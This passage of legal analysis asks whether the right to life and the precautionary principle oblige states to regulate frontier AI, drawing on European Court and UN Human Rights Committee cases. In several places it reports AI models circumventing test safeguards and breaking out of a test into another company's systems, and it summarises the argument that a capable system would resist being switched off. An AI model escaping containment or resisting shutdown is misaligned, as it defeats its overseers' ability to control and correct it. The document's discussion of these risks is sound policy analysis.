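State A owes other states a duty to prevent cross-border harm, but the right to life belongs to people, including State A's own residents. It protects them whatever the cause of death. If an attack on a hospital's computers kills patients, the right applies without anyone having to show that software resembles smoke or river pollution. Druzin and colleagues base part of their case for regulation on this right.

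The most important treaties for this question are the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life in Article 2, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects it in Article 6. The Convention binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, and a state that loses a case at the European Court of Human Rights must comply with the judgment. The Covenant binds more than 170 states. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of eighteen independent experts, interprets the Covenant and hears complaints under it, but its decisions do not have the force of a court judgment.

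Most frontier developers are in the United States and China. The United States is a party to the Covenant but cannot join the European Convention. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The most developed case law is European, so it binds neither country. It does bind Britain and France, which also have companies that develop large models.

### From a ban on killing to a duty to protect

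Both treaties restrict killing by the state and require the law to protect the right to life. Courts have derived positive obligations from the requirement to protect life. In June 1998, in a case about a British serviceman's exposure to nuclear tests, the European Court held that a state must take appropriate steps to safeguard lives as well as refrain from taking them unlawfully.

The leading case on threats from private people came four months later. A London schoolteacher had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. After several incidents that the police knew about, he shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. Nobody disputed that a state's primary duty was to have effective criminal laws and the means to enforce them, and Britain had both. The family argued that the police should also have stopped this particular man.

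In *Osman v. The United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that such a duty sometimes exists. Under the test quoted in the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Osman v. United Kingdom*, the authorities must have known, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identified people, and must have failed to take measures that could reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The Court added that the duty must not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden", given how unpredictable people are and how many calls the police have on their resources. It found no violation of Article 2 because there was no decisive stage at which the police should have known that the Osman family's lives were at such risk.

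Judges apply this test strictly. An English judgment reproduced in Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) describes the threshold as high and quotes an earlier ruling that called it "very high". *When Are States (Not) Obliged to Save Citizens' Lives?* (Briggs, 2022) finds a persistent inconsistency in the European and British cases, where judges praise the right to life as fundamental but restrict the duty when they apply it.

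A claim about frontier AI would usually fail under *Osman*. Before an attack on a hospital, for example, nobody can identify the patients who will die, and the government may know nothing about the attacker. However, *Osman* concerns what the police must do about a particular threat, so a state can comply with it and still have inadequate laws.

The European Court has also relaxed the requirement of identified victims where the state already controls the source of danger. *Kotilainen v. Finland* (2020) concerned a student who killed ten people at his college in 2008. The police had questioned him the day before about videos he had posted online, but let him keep his licensed pistol. The Court found no fault with Finland's gun laws and held that the police could not have known of a real and immediate risk to identifiable people. It still found a violation of Article 2, because misused firearms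 are so dangerous that the police should have taken the pistol as a precaution. A frontier model is less obviously dangerous than a pistol, but a state with no rules on frontier models is also further from compliance than Finland, which did regulate guns.

### Rules for dangerous activities

The main authority for a duty to regulate is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). Maşallah Öneryıldız lived in a slum beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In 1991, an expert report warned that methane from the tip could explode. Nobody dealt with the gas, and in April 1993 an explosion set off a landslide of refuse that killed 39 people, including nine members of his family.

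The government replied that he had built his house illegally. The Court rejected this defence because the authorities had tolerated the settlement for years. It held that they knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to people living near the tip, and that they could have installed a system to extract the gas without diverting excessive resources.

The judgment also requires states to have a legislative and administrative framework that effectively deters threats to life. Regulations on a dangerous activity must fit its special features and level of risk. They must cover "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision", and must oblige those involved to take practical measures to protect people. The public also has a right to information about the danger.

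Turkey already had rules on waste, and the tip broke them. The Court found the framework defective because the tip could open and keep operating without any coherent system of supervision. In a later case on hospitals in Portugal, the Court held that the duty to regulate includes making the rules work. The passage, quoted in a dissenting opinion published by Lexploria, expressly mentions "supervision and enforcement".

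In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the Court applied these principles to a natural hazard. Mudslides regularly threatened Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus. After one damaged the town's protective dam in 1999, a state institute asked for repairs and for observation posts to warn residents, but the authorities provided neither. In July 2000 new mudslides killed at least eight people, and the Court found a violation of Article 2. It said that judges should allow governments more latitude over natural disasters than over dangerous human activities, and developing AI is a human activity.

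A statute modelled on *Öneryıldız* would look much like the frontier AI laws that campaigners want. A developer would need permission to release a model, would have to secure it against theft and would be subject to inspection. It is unclear whether AI development is dangerous enough to require such a law. The Court said that the general duty applies to any activity, public or private, in which the right to life may be at stake, but it attached the detailed requirements to activities that are dangerous by their nature. The rubbish tip in *Öneryıldız* gave off methane regardless of anyone's intentions, whereas most uses of a frontier model endanger nobody. The comparison with the tip is stronger for a model whose developer's own tests suggest that it can help novices make weapons, or for an experiment in which models with reduced safeguards might escape.

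### A binding framework against a diffuse threat

The tip and the mudslides threatened people in known places. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court considered climate change, which almost everyone contributes to and suffers from. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change, which exposes them to deadly heatwaves. The Court let the association bring the claim but held that four individual women did not qualify as victims.

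The court found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated Article 8, which protects private and family life. It did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life, but said that the principles for both rights were largely similar. It held that a state's primary duty is to adopt regulations and measures capable of mitigating climate change, and to apply them in practice. The government must set targets and a timetable for cutting emissions and place them in "a binding regulatory framework at the national level". The court found serious gaps in Swiss law. Switzerland had not quantified its remaining emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had missed earlier targets.

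The case supports the argument for AI legislation because it shows that a state can violate human rights through a gap in its statutes, even when the threat is diffuse and nobody can attribute a particular death to it. A voluntary agreement with Swiss industry would not have been a binding framework.

But applying the ruling to AI without further justification would be risky. The judges declined to simply apply their older environmental cases to climate change, because they thought it was a different kind of problem. They relied on the scientific reports of the UN's climate panel and on targets that states had already accepted under the Paris Agreement. Frontier AI has no comparable scientific consensus and no agreed target. Even on climate change, the dissenting judge, Tim Eicke of Britain, thought the majority had created a new right and exceeded the permissible limits of interpretation.

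### The Covenant and "reasonably foreseeable threats"

The Covenant comes closer to an express duty to legislate. Article 2(2) requires each party to adopt "such laws or other measures as may be necessary" to give effect to the rights in the treaty where existing law does not already do so. The Human Rights Committee said in 2004 that this duty is unqualified and takes effect immediately, and that political or economic considerations do not excuse a failure to comply. The words "or other measures" leave governments some choice, but Article 6(1) narrows it for the right to life by requiring protection "by law".

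The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018) explains what the right to life requires of states. Under paragraph 18, states must have a legal framework to protect life, including criminal laws against intentional and negligent killing. They must also adopt "any appropriate laws or other measures" against all reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private persons and entities. Paragraph 21 requires states to exercise due diligence by taking reasonable measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens on them, and to continuously supervise private entities such as transport companies and hospitals.

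According to paragraph 7, a state may violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. State A could therefore be in breach on the day its developer releases a dangerous model. The Committee also says that states should, where necessary, have contingency plans for disasters, including "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". This makes it hard to deny that the right to life covers such attacks, although a contingency plan, such as one to keep hospitals open, is not a law on AI developers.

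A general comment is not binding in itself. The International Court of Justice said in *Diallo* (2010) that it should give "great weight" to the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant, because states created the Committee to supervise the treaty. The Committee's decisions on individual complaints have a similar status.

In one such decision, in 2019, the Committee found Paraguay responsible for the death of Rubén Portillo Cáceres, a farm worker who died after neighbouring soybean farms sprayed pesticides. Paraguay had rules on spraying, but had not enforced them against the private farms. A claimant would make a similar argument about AI, but the threat in Paraguay was local and people were already falling ill.

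The Committee was stricter about a more distant threat in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022). Eight Torres Strait Islanders complained, for themselves and six of their children, that Australia had done too little to cut emissions or protect their low-lying islands from the sea. The Committee found that the delay in building sea walls violated their rights to home and family life and to their culture as a minority. It found no violation of the right to life. The islands might become uninhabitable in ten to fifteen years, but the majority thought this left Australia time to act. Some members dissented on that point.

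*Billy* is a problem for arguments about human extinction from AI because State A can say that it still has time to legislate if the danger comes from systems that companies might build in ten years. That reply is weaker if the danger could arrive suddenly, because a model that can disable hospitals may not give the years of warning that rising seas do. The reply does not work for attacks that existing models can assist.

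### What the UN human rights office says about AI companies

The UN human rights office has applied these duties to AI in report A/HRC/62/33, which the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* dates to 18 June 2026. The UN Human Rights Council mandated the report in resolution 59/11, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), which it adopted without a vote.

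CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* summarises the report as saying that states must regulate private actors throughout the AI supply chain, including developers. According to the summary, supervisory authorities should have powers to investigate, enforce and require independent audits in higher-risk contexts. A state that followed this advice would normally need binding rules.

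According to García Salamanca, in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, the office applies to AI an existing due diligence standard that courts have developed over decades, and holds that a state ought to know of risks that scientific literature has already documented. States should therefore take more care because AI systems are opaque, and can't use that opacity to excuse their ignorance. García Salamanca thinks this effectively requires states to show that AI is safe before deployment, instead of requiring victims to prove harm. That goes further than *Öneryıldız*, where the Court asked what the authorities should have known and done about a danger that experts had already identified.

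The report also covers frontier AI less than its wording on developers might suggest. It focuses most on uses in welfare, policing, migration and the armed forces, and the bans it contemplates are on deploying AI in such settings. For companies, it recommends a "smart mix" of voluntary and binding measures, and García Salamanca notes that it proposes no mechanism to make states comply. Because it is the work of a UN office, it carries less weight than a general comment from the body that supervises the Covenant. The Council commissioned the report, but that does not mean its members accepted the conclusions.

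Volker Türk, who heads the office as High Commissioner for Human Rights, spoke more directly about frontier AI in *HRC 63*, his speech to the Council on 7 September 2026. Türk (2026) shared the concern that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety. He said that, at a minimum, countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains should agree on red lines, with independent verification. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'* reports that his spokeswoman mentioned the Hugging Face intrusion and explained that failures of powerful systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions.

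Türk published an open letter a week later. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026) quotes him as writing that self-regulation is "nowhere near sufficient" and that host states have "a particular obligation" to make frontier companies act responsibly. He wanted those states to require reports of serious incidents, verify what models can do and make human rights due diligence mandatory. He named the right to life among the rights under threat.

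The letter's reference to an obligation sounds like a statement of existing law, but the call for states to agree on red lines implies that they have not yet done so. Neither text settles what the law requires, because the High Commissioner cannot create obligations for states. Both may still matter as evidence, since a government that has received such warnings will find it harder to claim later that it could not have foreseen the danger.

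### Applying the tests to State A

An early version of this argument, from 2023, concerned the United States. The White House had updated its plan for AI research that year, and the plan mentioned the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". According to the argument, the government therefore foresaw a threat to life, licensing and supervision were well within its means, and a failure to regulate robustly could violate Article 6 of the Covenant. The release of ChatGPT, on the same argument, had made the danger real enough to meet even the stricter test in *Osman*.

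The last step of the argument is the weakest. ChatGPT made powerful AI easier to imagine, but it did not put an identified person at immediate risk of death. One sentence in a research plan shows only that officials had heard of a possibility, not how likely they thought it was or whether they had reason to expect it soon.

By late 2026, there was much better evidence that states knew of the risks. In September, leaders issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which said that frontier models pose serious risks if nobody manages them properly. It cited systems that had circumvented the safeguards around their tests. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the statement and want mandatory testing. Two days after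 it was published, developers told the UN Security Council that AI could escape human control and enable biological weapons, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News). If State A's president signed the statement, State A cannot easily argue that it knew of no danger.

A government that ignored all this might still be responsible for risks it ought to have known about. *Brincat v. Malta* (2014) concerned workers who had breathed in asbestos for years at a state-run shipyard. The European Court held that Malta should have known of the danger from the early 1970s at the latest, given the scientific knowledge then available, and that its later legislation had not protected the workers adequately. However, frontier AI does not have the long record of medical evidence that existed for asbestos by then.

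The claimant must then say what was foreseeable. It would be enough to show that models like the developer's were likely to help people carry out deadly attacks, without showing that an attack on the particular hospital was foreseeable. A fatal cyberattack is foreseeable by that standard. A claim about biological weapons would be harder because the evidence is uncertain, and a claim about human extinction would be harder still. Claimants would do better to start with attacks on hospitals than with extinction, and the statute they need might be much the same in either case.

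State A also has measures available, such as requiring developers to test models for dangerous abilities, protect those models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Court asks whether reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, so the claimant would not have to prove that testing would have saved the patients. State A could still reply, as it could under the no-harm rule, that the attacker would have used an equally capable foreign model instead.

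The European Court gives governments some latitude, called the *margin of appreciation*, because they know local conditions and answer to voters. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it gave states little latitude over whether to pursue climate targets but wide latitude over how to meet them. If judges treated AI the same way, State A could choose between licensing and compulsory audits but could not do nothing. They might well give State A more latitude than Switzerland received in that case, since no treaty sets a target for AI safety and the science is less settled. The Human Rights Committee does not rely on this doctrine in the same way, but it leaves states similar room by requiring reasonable measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens.

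A state must take reasonable care over dangers that it knows or ought to know about, and under *Osman* this duty must not impose a disproportionate burden. These limits largely answer a reader of the 2023 argument who objected that the duty would be very onerous, and asked whether the United States would have to prevent every death in the world that it could. Requiring a few wealthy companies to test their products is a modest burden compared with those in the European cases on dams and gas systems. The objection is stronger where the victims live abroad.

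### People in other countries

In the three-state example, the European Court would probably not hear a claim against State A over the patients who die in State C. On the same day as *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it decided the case of six young people in Portugal who had sued Portugal and 32 other states over climate change. It held that they were not within the jurisdiction of the other 32, even though those states controlled emissions on their own territory that contributed to warming in Portugal. State A's control over a software company on its territory is no better a basis for jurisdiction.

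The Human Rights Committee takes a broader view. Paragraph 22 of its general comment requires states to take "appropriate legislative and other measures" to ensure that activities on their territory are consistent with the right to life. This duty extends to companies based there whose activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad. State A's developer fits this description fairly well. Paragraph 22 also requires legislative *and* other measures, whereas paragraph 18 refers to laws *or* other measures. State A would argue that the impact was not "direct", because a user in State B decided to attack the hospital. That argument would be weaker if the model had attacked on its own.

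Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) points out that the Committee arguably expanded the usual idea of jurisdiction, which requires a state to have power over a person. The Committee asks instead whether the state has power over the person's *enjoyment of the right to life*. In a 2017 advisory opinion on environmental damage, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had similarly held that people abroad are within a state's jurisdiction if the state has effective control over the activities that harm them. The United States is not a party to the treaty that this court interprets.

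The United States rejected parts of the draft general comment in observations sent to the Committee in October 2017. It disputed the extension of states' duties to people abroad and the account of their duties over private actors. On the first point, it relies on Article 2(1) of the Covenant, which requires a state to ensure the rights of individuals "within its territory *and* subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads this to mean that a person must meet both conditions.

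One party's interpretation does not bind the others, and the International Court of Justice rejected such a strict reading in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, holding that the Covenant can apply to what a state does outside its territory. But Israel exercised control on the ground there, so a court could follow that opinion and still find that the United States has no jurisdiction over a hospital patient abroad whom an American company's model has harmed. Because the Committee's wider test is not binding and the United States, which has the most frontier developers, has rejected it, a duty to protect people in State C is arguable but not settled.

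The American objection about private actors is weaker, because the treaty requires states to *ensure* the right to life. Laws that restrained only officials would not protect people from murder by private individuals.

The problem of territory does not arise for State A's duty to its own residents. A model that can help an attacker shut down hospitals in State C can usually do the same in State A, so a law that requires testing before release protects patients in both countries. If State A must enact that law for its own people, it makes little practical difference that it owes the people of State C nothing under the Covenant. This argument fails only where the danger is entirely foreign, for instance if the developer blocks the model's dangerous features at home and sells them abroad.

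### How much would a court prescribe?

Courts that find a gap in a country's laws rarely draft the law to fill it. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the European Court said it could not be detailed or prescriptive about what Switzerland should do next, and left this to the Swiss authorities, supervised by the Council of Europe's governments. In *Billy* the Committee asked Australia to compensate the islanders and consult them about measures to keep their communities safe, but did not prescribe a climate statute. The International Court of Justice held in its 2025 climate opinion that states must protect the climate system to guarantee human rights. It said the measures for doing so *may* include legislation and the regulation of private actors, which is weaker wording than it used for the customary duty to prevent environmental harm.

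State A would also argue that it already protects life by law, since its criminal code punishes murder and negligent killing and its courts award damages. A court would probably accept this argument for most products that people misuse. But *Öneryıldız* suggests that such laws are not enough for an activity that could kill many people at once, because prosecution and compensation come after the deaths, and the Court required rules that oblige operators to prevent them. Whether State A needs new rules therefore depends on evidence of how dangerous particular models are, and a state whose developers make only ordinary chatbots may need none.

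Human rights can also be a reason to legislate where no court would order it. Britain is a party to both treaties, and in September 2026 its Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on equality, privacy and effective remedies, areas where people have already suffered harm from AI. The committee objects that existing law does not target the companies that create the systems. The government can reject these recommendations without breaking international law.

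If a resident of State A did win a case about a frontier model, the court would most likely find that the government had failed to put any binding preventive rules in place. State A could then comply by passing a licensing law, requiring testing under an existing regulator, or adopting another enforceable scheme that covered the danger. A claimant would find it much harder to win against a state that already had such a scheme but with weaker requirements than the claimant wanted.

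## Can a duty to legislate arise while experts disagree about the risk?

What a state must do to prevent cross-border harm or protect life depends on what it can foresee. Experts disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, so State A can defend its inaction by saying that it will legislate once they agree. The precautionary principle is meant to answer this kind of defence. It holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *The precautionary principle* (2016) traces the idea to German law of the 1970s.

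The fullest published argument for a duty to regulate AI, by Druzin and colleagues in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, relies on this principle. They focus on human extinction, and think that existing rules deal only with narrower problems, such as privacy, consumer safety and cybersecurity. They also concede that the science is unusually unsettled. Scientists disagree about whether there is any danger of extinction from AI, whereas with some other dangers they agree that the danger exists but cannot say how likely it is.

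### The argument in five premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so it binds states whether or not they have accepted it in a treaty.
2. It covers grave dangers to humanity of any kind, not only damage to the environment.
3. It requires states to act against such dangers and does not merely permit them to.
4. The possibility that AI will cause human extinction is serious enough to trigger it.
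5. The right to life gives it effect, as a duty to protect people that human rights courts and committees can apply.

If all of this is right, states must take regulatory action now, without waiting for the experts to agree.

### Is precaution a general principle of international law?

Druzin and colleagues can cite many sources for their first premise. Treaties on the ozone layer, climate change, biodiversity and the sea all refer to precaution, as does Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. But a trend falls short of established custom, and nearly all of these sources concern the environment.

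Governments have argued about the principle's status at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In the *Hormones* case, the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from animals treated with growth hormones. The European side argued that precaution was a rule of customary law, or at least a general principle. The United States called it an "approach" rather than a principle, and Canada said it might one day become a general principle. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body declined to settle the question, calling a ruling unnecessary and "probably imprudent". But it held that precaution could not override the explicit treaty rule that governments must base food safety measures on an assessment of the risks.

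A second WTO case concerned genetically modified crops. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the main measure as a political decision by European governments to stop approving these products until they had agreed on stricter rules. In its 2006 report, the panel again left the principle's status open, observing that the legal debate was continuing and that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law.

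These reports are old, and neither rejected the principle. The International Court of Justice went further in its 2025 climate opinion, but it accepted precaution only as a guide to existing rules, which is not enough to support the first premise. Used this way, precaution can make State A's existing duties stricter, but it does not create new ones.

### Does it apply outside the environment?

The second premise has respectable support. Druzin and colleagues point out that the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns, and that states have taken a precautionary approach to hazardous chemicals and food safety. An EU court has held that precaution is a general principle of EU law, protecting health and consumer safety as well as the environment. Philippe Sands and Jacqueline Peel, who wrote a leading textbook on environmental law with two colleagues, also think that precaution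 has a role outside environmental law.

The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst disagreed in 2007, arguing that precaution in general international law extends only to the environment. The Appellate Body had been almost as cautious in *Hormones*, saying that precaution outside environmental law "still awaits authoritative formulation".

The examples from outside environmental law also either permit precaution without requiring it or bind only some states, and this weakness matters more for AI than the number of examples. The WTO's agreement on food safety allows a member to adopt provisional measures, such as banning a product, on the information it has when the scientific evidence is insufficient. A government that is not worried about the product can leave it on sale without breaching the provision. EU law does require the authorities to act against some uncertain risks to health, but those duties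 bind only the EU and its members.

### A duty to act, or permission to act?

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration provides that a lack of full certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures", but it does not prescribe any particular measure. A state that declines to regulate AI because it thinks regulation would cost too much, or because it would rather pay for safety research, is not relying on uncertainty. The Declaration is also not a binding treaty.

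Some jurists read more into the principle. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge of the International Court of Justice, wrote that one could understand it as potentially an obligation to act. Trouwborst was firmer, and held that states must act wherever there are reasonable grounds for concern about serious or irreversible harm. He meant harm to the environment, however, so he rejects the second premise even though he strongly supports the third. James Crawford, another judge of the Court, read the principle more modestly, as *justifying* regulation while a risk remains uncertain. On that reading, State A could defend an AI statute against a trading partner's complaint, but State C could not complain that State A has no statute.

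The 2011 seabed opinion is more helpful to State C. The chamber treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a state that already had a duty to prevent damage had to act on "plausible indications of potential risks". Precaution lowered the amount of evidence needed to trigger that duty but did not create it. State C can use the same reasoning about AI if it establishes a duty from another source, such as the no-harm rule or the right to life.

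A much stronger version of the principle would reverse the burden of proof, requiring a company to show that its product is safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that this version lacks sufficient international support, but they think it suits AI. They borrow Judge Christopher Weeramantry's argument, from a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, that the party creating a danger usually holds most of the information about it. They conclude that states should not authorise AI products until their potential adverse effects are fully understood.

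In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice said that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the river treaty, but that it did not reverse the burden of proof. The standard that Druzin and colleagues propose would also be nearly impossible to meet, because developers do not fully understand even the models they already sell. Weeramantry's point is a stronger argument for making developers disclose what they know.

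### How much evidence makes a threat?

Extinction would be serious and irreversible, so the fourth premise depends on how much evidence is needed before a possible harm counts as a threat. The tests that courts and writers have proposed don't require a calculated probability. The seabed chamber asked for plausible indications, Trouwborst for reasonable grounds for concern, and the EU's Court of Justice for "serious scientific information" that points to a potential risk.

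Druzin and colleagues rely on experts' alarm. They cite a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language and computing, in which over a third thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also explain how this might happen in theory, arguing that a very capable system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not achieve the goal once it was off.

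They compare this with the position of small island states in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said that these states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The comparison is fair about the danger of waiting, but less so about the evidence. By 1991 scientists could measure the build-up of greenhouse gases and explain how they trap heat, and disagreed mainly about how much warming would follow and how soon. A survey of AI researchers measures what they believe, and many of them may never have studied the question.

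The warnings probably amount to a threat under the most lenient tests, since it is hard to call a danger implausible when a large minority of the field takes it seriously. But weak evidence is a better reason for a government to investigate a danger than to ban the activity that might cause it.

### Cyanide in Baia Mare

The fifth premise is easier to test, because the European Court of Human Rights has decided cases about uncertain dangers. In Baia Mare, Romania, a partly state-owned company used sodium cyanide to extract gold from mining waste. A dam at the site broke in January 2000, and the pollution spread to neighbouring countries. The Council of Europe's case summary *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) reports Hungary's estimate that the leak killed 1,000 tonnes of fish. It also reports that the Romanian government then issued the company new environmental permits.

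Vasile Tătar lived with his family about 100 metres from the plant and blamed the pollution for his son's asthma. The European Court of Human Rights found that he had not proved this. Doctors had diagnosed the asthma before the plant opened, and researchers did not know what dose of cyanide would make such an illness worse. A local hospital's figures showed some increase in respiratory disease, but the judges found this insufficient. They said they might have reasoned from probabilities if the family had produced convincing statistics.

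Romania still lost. The court held that the serious and substantial risk to the family's health and well-being was enough to trigger a duty to protect them, even without proof that the plant had made anyone ill. The evidence of that risk was good. An official study from 1993 had warned what would happen if the dams gave way, and the accident confirmed it. Tests had also found pollutants above the legal limits near the family's home. The authorities had not properly assessed the risks before they let the plant open, and they had never published the study.

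Druzin and colleagues cite *Tătar* as an authority on the right to life. But the court chose to examine the family's right-to-life complaint under the right to private and family life, where governments usually have more latitude. The judges also relied quite lightly on the precautionary principle, describing it as *recommending* that states not delay and drawing the duty itself from the European Convention on Human Rights.

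### Toxic waste near Naples

*Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (January 2025) better supports the fifth premise. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and private individuals had dumped, buried and burned toxic waste in an area around Naples and Caserta with 2.9 million inhabitants. The European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had violated the right to life of people who lived there. Italy did not seriously dispute that the waste was dangerous, but argued that nobody had proved a link between the pollution and any particular applicant's illness.

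The court did not require such proof. It asked whether there was a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, and whether it was imminent, meaning close to the applicants in place and time. The applicants had lived for years in towns that the government itself had listed as affected, so both conditions were met. Because the general risk had long been known, uncertainty about its precise effect on each person's health could not cancel the duty to protect them; otherwise, a state could avoid the duty by failing to investigate.

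The judges relied on several kinds of evidence that Italy had known of the danger:

- Prosecutors had been investigating illegal dumping since the early 1990s.
- A parliamentary inquiry reported in 1996 that deaths from cancer had doubled in 35 towns in the area.
- In 1997, a former member of one of the criminal groups told parliament that they were burying waste on a large scale. The government kept his evidence secret until 2013.
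- Medical studies published in 2004 and 2005 found more cancer where there were illegal dumps. They did not prove that the dumps had caused it, but the court thought that they raised credible concerns.
- In 2011, the US Navy took precautions to protect its own staff in the area.

Italy's first duty was to find out where the pollution was and how bad. It then had to manage the risks it found, study the health effects, combat the dumping and inform the public. Before 2013 it had done little of this systematically. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), the judges told Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up independent monitoring and create a public information platform.

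Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, points out that *Cannavacciuolo* was the first pollution case in which the court found a violation of the right to life. She regards the ruling as an important extension of existing doctrine, not a revolution, and notes that it came only after decades of inaction by the state. In the next large pollution case, 153 people brought a claim over a foundry near Salerno and won in May 2025 (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *Private Life and Right to Life at Risk*). According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Andrea Saccucci scores again Strasbourg Court over large scale industrial pollution*, the judges in that case considered only the right to private life, mainly because they found the facts different from those of *Cannavacciuolo*.

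The substances in *Tătar* and *Cannavacciuolo*, cyanide and dioxins, were known to be poisonous. The uncertainty was about whom they had harmed and how badly. Some risks from frontier AI are similar. If criminals are known to use AI models in cyberattacks, State A cannot demand proof that a particular model will kill a particular patient. But experts disagree about whether the danger of extinction exists at all, and neither judgment holds that a state must act against a danger whose existence is disputed.

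### Would precaution do more harm than good?

Some opponents of regulation argue that precaution is bad policy, whatever its legal status. The American law professor John McGinnis sees an "overwhelming case" against using existential risks as a reason to regulate AI now. He argues that the benefits of AI are certain and large while the danger is remote and disputed, so governments should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in 2019 that precautionary rules would limit innovation and discourage people from adopting AI. They believed existing laws or more nuanced rules could deal with the real problems.

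Both positions resemble the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strong version of the principle is paralysing because every option carries risks. A rule that delays a dangerous model may also delay a medicine the model would have helped to discover, so a principle that treats any possible harm as a reason to stop would forbid both the model and the rule.

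Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself made an exception for catastrophes. When a danger could be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, he recommended an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which regulators should allow a large margin of safety. They should still choose the cheapest effective measures, but they need not first show that the expected benefits exceed the costs.

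The missing probability matters because the expected loss depends on it. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means an expected loss of eight million lives, which would justify very expensive precautions. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives, and almost any other use of the money would save more. When experts disagree by such large factors, regulators cannot use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to choose between these answers, but Sunstein's exception at least gives them a way to decide.

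The reply answers anyone who cites Sunstein as an opponent of all precaution, but it gives less support to the legal argument. Sunstein was advising governments on good policy, and even Druzin and colleagues say only that his principle would *justify* intervention. The principle may also weigh against intervention, because delaying a frontier model that could help stop a deadly pandemic would itself risk a catastrophe.

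McGinnis's advice to wait depends on governments learning more in time, but developers hold the most relevant evidence. A government that wants to decide later, on better evidence, therefore has a reason to require disclosure now.

### What kind of law?

Druzin and colleagues say the form of regulation is beyond the scope of their article and invite others to examine it. This leaves a large gap in the case for a duty to legislate, because the law a state needs depends on the risk it wants to prevent. If the worry is that customers will misuse a model, the state can require the developer to test it before release. If the worry is that a very capable model will escape from the company training it, a rule about release comes too late, and the state would have to regulate training and internal use.

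The article cites the European case law that calls for rules on the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. That case law gives a general outline for a statute, but it does not settle whether a legislature should permit a training run that some experts think could end in disaster and others think harmless. If State A required testing and State B imposed a moratorium, both would have taken regulatory action, and the five premises would not show that either had done too little.

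### What a state could foresee by late 2026

Governments had heard the warnings about extinction before the article appeared. Druzin and colleagues recount that Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Like the White House research plan of the same year, the speech shows only that officials knew about the fear.

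The evidence of 2026 was more specific, though much stronger for some risks than for others:

| Risk | Evidence by late 2026 | What was still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals were already using general-purpose AI in attacks | How much harm AI adds to what they would do anyway |
| Biological weapons | Some developers' tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices | How far that help raises the real danger |
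| Loss of control | OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's systems | Whether people could regain control of a far more capable system |
| Human extinction | Theoretical arguments and warnings from experts | Whether it can happen at all, and how likely it is |

Researchers can measure misuse, at least roughly. They can compare how far novices get with a dangerous task when one group has a model and another has only a search engine, and they can count attacks and examine the code. Nobody can run a comparable trial for extinction. The Hugging Face intrusion is some evidence about loss of control, but the companies involved discovered and dealt with it, so it is very different from humanity permanently losing control.

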